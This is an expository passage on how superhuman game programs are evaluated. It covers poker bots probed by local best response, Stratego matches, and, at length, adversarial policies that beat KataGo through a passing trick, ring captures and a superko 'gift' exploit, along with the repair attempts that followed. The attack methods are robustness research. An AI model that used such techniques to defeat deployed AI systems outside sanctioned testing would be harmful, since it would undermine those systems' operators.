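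Libratus faced a harder test in January 2017, when it played four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did. It beat all four. The match lasted 20 days, from morning to evening. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a paper on the AIVAT family of methods, cites the match as an example of how costly it is to demonstrate superhuman play. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. The interval in the table is derived from this p-value.

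Libratus also changed during the match. Its strategy covered only certain bet sizes in the early rounds of a hand, and it rounded other bets to the nearest size. Every night it computed proper replies to some of the unfamiliar sizes that the professionals had used most, so they were in effect looking for gaps that the program closed overnight. The result therefore applies to Libratus with its nightly updates, and a version without them might have done worse.

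Brown and Sandholm also found that changes that help a program in matches can make it easier to exploit. When they removed rarely used actions from the simpler version of Libratus, it went from losing 8 mbb/g against the best earlier program to winning 18, though both figures are within the margin of error. But removing those actions makes play more predictable, which helps an opponent who adapts. The full program kept them in the later betting rounds.

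A similar conflict arises over how to recalculate a strategy in the middle of a hand. The usual method was to assume that the opponent had played as expected up to that point. Programs that did this won more matches than those using safer methods, so developers preferred it. Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in scaled-down games, where they could compute exploitability exactly. In one game the usual method gave the lowest exploitability, but in another it made the program several times more exploitable than not recalculating. The safe method reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game.

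### Local best response

Nobody can compute exact exploitability for full no-limit hold'em, but researchers can find a lower bound on how exploitable a program is. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, did this with an attacker called local best response (LBR), which needs full access to the program's action probabilities.

Local best response (LBR) starts by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If the program rarely raises with weak cards, a raise makes weak cards less likely. LBR then compares its own options, assuming that nobody will bet again after its next action to keep the calculation short.

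Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds and LBR has a 55% chance of winning. Checking, which means passing without a bet, is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. If LBR bets 10, the program may fold 40% of the time. It will usually fold its weaker hands, so LBR wins only 45% of the hands in which the program calls. The bet is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1,

so LBR bets. It plays many thousands of hands in this way and records its average winnings.

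The average winnings of local best response (LBR) against a strategy are a lower bound on that strategy's exploitability. LBR follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response would. But it may win much less, because it looks only one action ahead.

Lisý and Bowling tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the ones that finished second and third in 2016. Against local best response (LBR), every program lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. In the competition itself, differences of about 20 mbb/g had separated the top three. Most of the weakness came from the way these programs group similar hands and treat them as identical, which makes them misjudge how strong their cards are, an error LBR doesn't make.

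| Program | Most that LBR won (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Always fold | 750 |
| DeepStack | nothing (it lost at least 383) |

These figures don't mean that a good player could win 3,000 mbb/g from Slumbot, because a person doesn't know the exact probabilities behind the program's play and can't update more than a thousand possible hands after every bet. The test shows that the weakness exists and that matches between programs had not revealed its size. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

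DeepStack did much better. Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against it with four different sets of permitted bets, and LBR lost every time. These losses are encouraging, but they don't set an upper limit on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling had already shown that such a result can be very misleading. They built a program that distinguishes every possible hand but considers only a few bet sizes. When LBR was restricted to those same sizes, it lost 536 mbb/g, although a true best response with the same restriction would have won 90 mbb/g. When LBR could choose from 56 options in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

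DeepStack's developers also proved an upper bound on exploitability, but it doesn't cover the program that played the professionals. The bound depends on how accurate the program's value estimates are and how long it calculates. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and the developers acknowledge that this breaks the proof. They say the LBR results don't prove DeepStack flawless, only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search, which seems fair. The evidence for DeepStack is therefore far better than it was for Slumbot, but it includes no exploitability figure comparable to the one for Cepheus.

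### Why the guarantee fails with more players

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose on average. The two-player argument relies on the fact that whatever one player loses, the other wins. With three players, Anna might make a mistake that costs her 1 chip and Ben 2, while Carl wins 3. Ben's strategy can still be part of an equilibrium, because Anna gains nothing by making the mistake, but he loses chips anyway. Two opponents who cooperate can make him lose even more.

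Players may also choose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. This problem doesn't arise between two players with directly opposed interests, because their strategies form an equilibrium even if each comes from a different one.

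Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on a game-theoretic target and designed Pluribus to consistently beat elite professionals in practice. The claim that Pluribus is superhuman rests on its match results.

Those results are good but not overwhelming. Each of the professionals had won more than $1 million at poker. In the format with five people, Pluribus won 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25, even after AIVAT reduced the variance. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which tests only whether the program wins. The ordinary 95% interval just includes zero. In the other format, Darren Elias lost 40 mbb/g with a standard error of 22, and Chris Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20. Ferguson's result is not significant on its own. Pluribus won in both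 formats, and the combined results make it likely that it was better than its opponents. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown says he would "certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance".

Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus won at a fairly steady rate over the 12 days of the first format, and they take this as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study each other's habits. But 10,000 hands gives players little time to find a weakness, and luck obscures the results of any experiment they try. Brown and Sandholm suggest that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but Pluribus's methods have no such guarantee in six-player poker either.

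### Stratego

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The equilibrium guarantee applies in principle, but each side can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em. The methods that worked for poker require too much computation with so much hidden information, so claims about Stratego programs also depend on matches.

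DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence of how DeepNash compares with top human players. Most strong players had already left the site, and those who remained didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's typical weaknesses or to expect that a tactic that worked once would work again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. These games support the argument, although Sokota and colleagues are not neutral, because they built a competing program. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

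The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom its developers call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. For the 16 decisive games, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 70% to nearly 100%. The match conditions make the result more convincing. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely repeat anything that worked. He had three weeks in which to prepare between games, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

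The group ran longer series at Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side. A version of Ataraxos that did not search ahead beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. If the two were equally strong, the program would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. The full program then beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had already seen its starting arrangements and similar play in the first 50 games.

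Niemeijer was therefore looking for weaknesses in a fixed opponent, which few of the people in the poker matches had much chance to do. His failure to find a reliable one is evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, though it comes from one person and a small number of games. During development, Sokota and colleagues found that the program often became easy to exploit when they let its play become predictable too early in training.

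## Attackers trained to beat Go programs

Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness in Ataraxos. A computer can search much more thoroughly by playing the same opponent over and over and learning which moves lead to wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker that learned from about a million games against KataGo. They call such an attacker an adversarial policy and the program it attacks the victim. After training, the attacker won 97.3% of its games against a version of KataGo that should beat any professional, even though beginners can beat the attacker.

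### Liberties, capture and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but can't fill the last point of either while the other is still open. A group without two eyes can survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. If it can do neither, it is dead, even if it stays on the board until the end. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

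### How the attacker learns

Given a position, KataGo's neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo normally searches ahead by running the network on positions that could follow. The number of positions it examines is called the number of visits. Without search, it picks a move directly from the network's move probabilities.

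Wang and colleagues let their attacker query KataGo's network on any position, but did not give it the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

KataGo learned Go through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. The attacker's training was similar, with a few important changes:

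1. The attacker starts with a small, random network that needs about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's for each position.
2. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which doesn't learn from the games. The attacker trains only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.
3. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses its own network to explore its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent chooses moves the way the searching program does.
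4. The first opponent is an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the attacker wins more than half its games, it moves on to a stronger version. After it reaches the newest network, the opponent's search increases in stages up to 131,072 visits, and the attacker has to win 75% of games to advance.

The opponent's strength must increase gradually because a random player would lose almost every game against the newest KataGo and so have few wins to learn from.

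The predictions in step 3 are approximate. They come from KataGo's network without search, so they underestimate KataGo when it does search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They used the predictions without search for their main results.

### The passing trick

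The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's newest network, which played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

This attacker secured one corner and scattered some stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. But these games used computer rules, which score the board largely as it stands and count an empty area for a player only if no opposing stones border it. KataGo therefore lost most of its territory because of the scattered stones. It could have captured them, but it passed instead, and the game ended when the attacker passed too.

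In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in this way in 247 and lost all of them. After its last move, it typically estimated that it was ahead by about 135 points, although it was one pass away from losing by 86.

Some Go players suspected that KataGo was only following human etiquette, but Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make it do so. KataGo also lost under rules it had trained on. The result is still weak evidence about KataGo as people normally use it, because the attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with 8 visits and to zero with 32. Without search, KataGo is fragile in general. A program that played random legal moves near the edge won 45% of games when KataGo had Black.

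Wang and colleagues also blocked the trick easily, by adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness, in how KataGo judges groups of stones that form a ring. Training this attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, 14.0% of the estimated 15,881 used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits per move.

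A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. The attacker played badly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, which KataGo surrounded with a ring of stones. From move 74, the attacker slowly enclosed the ring from outside while KataGo mostly played elsewhere. At any time before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for only a few months might find. It didn't, and the loss of the ring decided the game.

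KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so it loses heavily if the capture fails. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, by margins of 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

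The attack also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | at least 99.6% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1% to 98.2% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 57% to 84% |

The attacker used 600 visits throughout. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, which explains the small samples in the last two rows. Those samples are still large enough to show that the attacker wins more often than it loses.

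More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues collected ten positions from games that an earlier version of the attacker had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, each at KataGo's last chance to save the game. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the finished attacker set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

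### How strong the victims were

KataGo had not played rated games against top professionals at these settings, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength. They started from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against four Korean professionals and assumed that ELF would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time. A 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of nearly 400 Elo points. The top player was rated 3845, so they put ELF at 4245 or more. They put its final version, about 150 points stronger, at 4395. The best network from KataGo's original 2019 paper was about as strong as this final version.

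They then compared that older KataGo network with the one they attacked. Without search, the newer network won only 27 of 3,200 games against the older one at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Raising the older network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, the setting ELF had used, would add roughly 834 points to its rating. The newer network without search therefore has an estimated rating of 4395 − 823 − 834 = 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits it gains 1,762 points to reach 4500, more than 600 above the best human player. By this estimate, KataGo passes the top human rating at around 128 visits.

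The assumed 90% is slightly generous, because 20 wins in 20 games only support a win rate of at least about 83%. Using 83% would lower the result by about 120 points, which still leaves KataGo more than 500 points ahead. A more basic problem is that the calculation adds rating gaps from different pairings, which works only if strength is transitive. The attack shows that in Go it isn't always.

There is also some direct evidence from the online server KGS, where a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked alongside some of Europe's 100 best players. KataGo gets much stronger with search, so at 4,096 visits it is very likely far better than any person in ordinary play, even if the figure of 4500 is hundreds of points off.

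### A lower bound on exploitability

The attacker's win rate also puts a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If both sides played perfectly, each would average 0.5 per game, but the attacker averaged 0.973 against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Ignoring sampling error and assuming the attacker played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. At ten million visits, the lower bound is 0.22.

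Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had developed approximate best response, a general method for finding such bounds. When the opponent's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a learning problem for one player, and the best solution is the best response. Local best response finds such bounds in poker, but it uses a hand-written rule to judge positions. Approximate best response replaces that rule with a neural network that learns to judge positions, so it works in other games.

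They first tested the method where the best possible result is known or easy to guess. Against opponents who moved at random, it usually earned at least 95% of what a perfect attacker would. Wang and colleagues report that in Go, the method beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when AlphaZero didn't search, and in 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

However, it is unclear whether this AlphaZero was superhuman. Nobody had tested that copy against people or against KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. Their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, depending on which programs they used for comparison. The KataGo result is stronger evidence that a program can be far better than people in ordinary play and still lose to a learned attacker most of the time.

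### An attacker that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues tested the attacker against people to rule out the possibility that it had beaten KataGo by playing better Go. That would have been an advance in computer Go and would have revealed no particular weakness in KataGo. A novice on the team beat the attacker as both Black and White. The team also put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

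Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, forming a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors. This loop includes KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in existence, although some researchers had argued that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

The attacker had one handicap against people, because its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo. Midway through training, the attacker was getting better against the newest network and worse against an early, weak one. When the weak network was far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group under attack.

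### What a 3.5% win rate implies

Without further training, the attacker also won some games against two other strong programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%), even though its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

These win rates sound low, but they are remarkable for such a weak player. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from 2023, one of the attack's developers works out what they would mean as ratings. Suppose that ELF is only as strong as the world's top player, who had a rating of 3828 at the time. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 3.5% against such an opponent is behind by

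400 × log10(0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 576 points.

The attacker's rating would then be about 3828 − 576 = 3252, which would place it in the world's top 250. ELF is probably stronger than any person, which would make the implied rating higher. But the developer, who describes himself as a weak amateur, beats the attacker.

The rating is imprecise because it depends on five wins. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 1.1% to 8%, which corresponds to ratings between roughly 3050 and 3400. The attacker's results against people imply a much lower rating. Wang and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol is about 2,070 points stronger than GNU Go, an old program that ranks at 10 or 11 kyu. That puts GNU Go no higher than about 1760 on the same scale, and the attacker ranks below it. The attacker's rating is therefore lower against people than against programs by about 1,500 points or more, and no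 single rating could predict both sets of results.

### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He is a strong amateur, and the forum post compares his level to that of an international master in chess. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. From those 15 games, his true win rate can be estimated at 68% or more.

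Pelrine then gave the program handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and still won. A professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. Shin Jin-seo lost a game to KataGo despite a two-stone head start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

His method closely follows the attacker's games. He builds a small group inside the program's area, lets the program surround it, and loosely encloses the surrounding stones. He then fills their liberties while the program plays elsewhere. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game, which takes skill.

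People disagree about how much credit Pelrine deserves. One commenter on the forum post objects that the strategy came from a training run with a large computing budget and Pelrine merely carried it out. The post's author compares him to a chess player who prepares an opening with an engine and then applies it alone at the board. This seems fair for the games themselves, since Pelrine had to adapt a general plan to new positions. But the objection matters when judging what ordinary play can reveal about a program. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their attacker found it.

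### Why KataGo miscounts rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional. In each of its main layers, information about a point can spread only to neighbouring points, so it takes many layers to cross the board. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, if a total of 3 arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty to its north, a total of 4 continues to the west.

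This method counts each liberty once in a line of stones or a group that branches like a tree, but in a large ring it can go around more than once and count the same liberties again. For a ring with 5 liberties, the total would be 5 after one lap and 10 after two. A group that is nearly out of liberties can therefore look very safe.

A correct method would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which is harder to learn, and KataGo's training did little to encourage this. Wu estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, excluding those that are safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

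The post's author doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which one group surrounds another. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when the surrounding stones form a ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the errors disappeared.

Wang and colleagues found the same thing in a position from a real game. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and altered the score by at most a point, but it greatly changed KataGo's evaluation. Inside the network, the difference between the two positions was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer. These experiments show that the ring causes the error, but not that the network makes the error by counting liberties twice. Wu was a little over 70% confident that the main idea was right.

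Separate evidence supports his claim about rarity. KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small fraction of games, at first about 0.08%, started from positions with rings, and its evaluations of many such positions changed greatly within two months. Such a small addition would probably have made little difference if rings had already been common in its training. However, newly trained attackers could still beat the updated program.

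Convolution now looks less important. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which each layer can combine information from the whole board. They estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to an attacker that was adapted to it and also captured rings. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to Wang and colleagues' original attacker.

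The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. The rest of Wu's account could still be right, because a method that doesn't track which points it has counted is simpler in any kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against copies of itself meets opponents that misjudge rings in the same way, so those opponents have little reason to attack a ring.

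## Attempts to repair the Go programs

If self-play rarely produces large rings, the obvious repair is to add rings to the training games. The results also help show how broad the weakness is. Teaching KataGo the known positions should also stop attackers trained later if it has a single bug, but if it misjudges rings in many separate ways, a new attacker should be able to find positions that the repair missed.

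### KataGo's own retraining

KataGo's developers began this retraining in December 2022. They wrote the first ring positions by hand, based on the original attacker's strategy, and added more as online players found other arrangements. The share of self-play games that started from such positions later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The retraining worked against the attacker it was designed for, which stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with newer networks. Each attacker in this table captures rings:

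| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 97% | n/a | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | n/a | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The last column shows the total computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the total used to train the network. The figure for the original attacker is 10% instead of Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computation needed to train KataGo.

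In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network to its training. At 4,096 visits, that attacker had won 65% of its games against the December network, but it won only 3% against the May 2024 network. Another attacker, which built larger rings, beat the May network more often than the previous attacker had beaten the December one.

The retraining seemed to leave fewer ways to win. The attacker that beat the December network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other shapes still worked reliably. People also found this attack hard to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network with it at 512 visits. The larger ring was easier, and he used it to beat the same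 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started training one attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. They hoped it would explore other strategies, and it found a completely different weakness. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits. Its training used 6% as much computation as the network's. They estimate that the network needs only 64 visits to play better than any person.

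The attack relies on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position:

1. KataGo has a single stone beside one of the attacker's dead groups.
2. KataGo adds a second stone next to it, for no good reason.
3. The attacker captures both stones by placing one of its own.
4. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the position before step 2, so the rule forbids it.
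5. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker uses its next move to make a second eye. The dead group is now alive.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. The same mistake at move 344 brought a large dead group back to life, and another mistake at move 366 decided the game.

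KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

More search largely prevents the mistake, probably because the damage follows within a few moves. Pelrine copied the attack when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He set up the right positions, but KataGo didn't give away the stones.

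KataGo's developer also added gift positions to the training in February 2024. The gift attacker then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, which puts its true win rate below about 2%. The gift weakness looks more like a single bug than the ring weakness does. However, the original ring attacker had also stopped winning before newly trained ones succeeded, so the gift attacker's losses don't show that the bug is gone.

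### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used only a small share of ring positions and mostly waited for outsiders to find new ones. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method, alternating between training the program and training its attacker. They started with the 2022 network and the original attacker.

In each round, KataGo played 18% of its new training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker. The rest were self-play games, meant to preserve its ordinary strength. When KataGo's results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the attacker against it. They ran nine rounds.

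KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker from the previous round, and it still beat the earlier attackers. It rarely won every game, although the attackers play badly. The ninth attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, then beat the final version in most games at 4,096 visits.

This attacker had an advantage, because it descended from attackers that had trained against every earlier version of the program. An outsider would probably have access only to the finished product. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers that never played the intermediate versions:

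| Attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | n/a | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New attacker, from an early version of the original | 81% | 4% | n/a | 5% |
| New attacker, from the finished original | 91% | 5% | n/a | 9% |

All of these attackers captured rings, including the one that started from a version that had not yet learned to capture them. They differed in the size and position of the ring, and especially in the stones inside it. Someone who knows how to beat one of the attackers could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's training carried over less easily from one variation to the next, which is the best evidence that the ring weakness is broad.

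The experiment may still underestimate what the method can do. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 days on a V100 graphics card (GPU-days), about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to retrain KataGo. Faster ways of training attackers would allow many more rounds. In three rounds the attacker remained weak at 16 visits or more, so KataGo may have learned little from playing it in the next round.

The retraining also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Someone who chose between the two programs by rating would therefore pick the one that is easier to exploit. Tseng and colleagues had accepted the risk of weaker ordinary play because robustness was their priority.

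### Replacing the convolutional network

Tseng and colleagues' third defence was a vision transformer, which they trained for 563 GPU-days using only its self-play games. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, estimates the transformer's rating at 3877 with 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, the transformer won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening, and won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

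At the same setting, the transformer lost 78% of its games to the adapted ring attacker, and Pelrine also beat it by hand. But adapting the attacker took 409 GPU-days, 73% as much as training the transformer. Including the training inherited from the original attacker, the adapted one took 4.7 times as much computation to train as the transformer.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program in the same way. The attacker adapted to the transformer also beat this program, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable to ring attacks early in training and grew more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger. The transformer reached a somewhat higher level of play before this happened, so it may be slightly more robust.

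A mixed design seems to help a little more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. It raised the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%. Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to ring positions.

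These results weaken David Wu's original explanation, which relied on convolution. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, an interview published by Go Magic in March 2026, Wu gives a broader explanation that could also apply to transformers. He thinks networks learn shortcuts that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings.

His example is a shortcut for judging eyes. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false, so it won't keep the group alive. But a ring can survive with two eyes that both look false by this test. People find this confusing at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it, whereas a network needs many examples.

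### Three definitions of robustness

Whether these repairs count as progress depends on what "robust" means. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions.

The first, human robustness, concerns blunders that a person would avoid. Its definition uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result than the program, without the benefit of hindsight. The observer decides when the person takes over because the person would otherwise have to know the program's weaknesses in advance or play better than it throughout.

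None of the repaired programs met this demanding standard. In the games with ring attackers, an amateur could almost always have saved the program by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. The amateur could defend against the gift attack just by keeping the two stones.

The second definition, training-compute robustness, is the smallest amount of computation that can train an attacker to win a chosen share of games without using more computation per move than the program. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so experiments can only set an upper limit on this amount. Training an attacker to win 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits requires at most 9% of the computation used to train the network.

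A copy of any program would win half its games against the original, so reaching a 50% win rate against a program never requires more compute than training that program did.

The third definition, inference-compute robustness, measures how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The repaired programs did fairly well by this measure against the gift attacker and the two new attackers from the nine-round experiment. They needed more search against the strongest ring attackers than they would need to beat their own copies.

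### How much the repairs helped

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply. Before the retraining, the original attacker won 72% of games at ten million visits. The best attacker against the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits, even though KataGo was searching less than a hundredth as much. After the nine-round training, an attacker that had not played the intermediate versions won about one game in 20 at 4,096 visits.

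It is less clear that attacks came to require more compute. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network had received 3,671 GPU-days of training, compared with 2,223 for the original. But only 293 of those GPU-days were new, because its training started from an existing attacker. KataGo's network had received about 8,000 GPU-days of further training since December, most of it ordinary self-play. Someone who already has an attacker can therefore adapt it with relatively little compute after each repair.

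With little search, the nine-round version was even easier to attack than the unrepaired program. One new attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to reach that level against the 2022 network.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but none of their defences withstood new attacks. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. It might, but nobody knows how large the collection would have to be, because the attackers were still finding new kinds of rings after nine rounds.

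### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Two groups racing to capture each other can differ in liberties, eye size and many other features, and three or four groups may be involved at once. Some combination is likely to be missing no matter how many examples the developers add.

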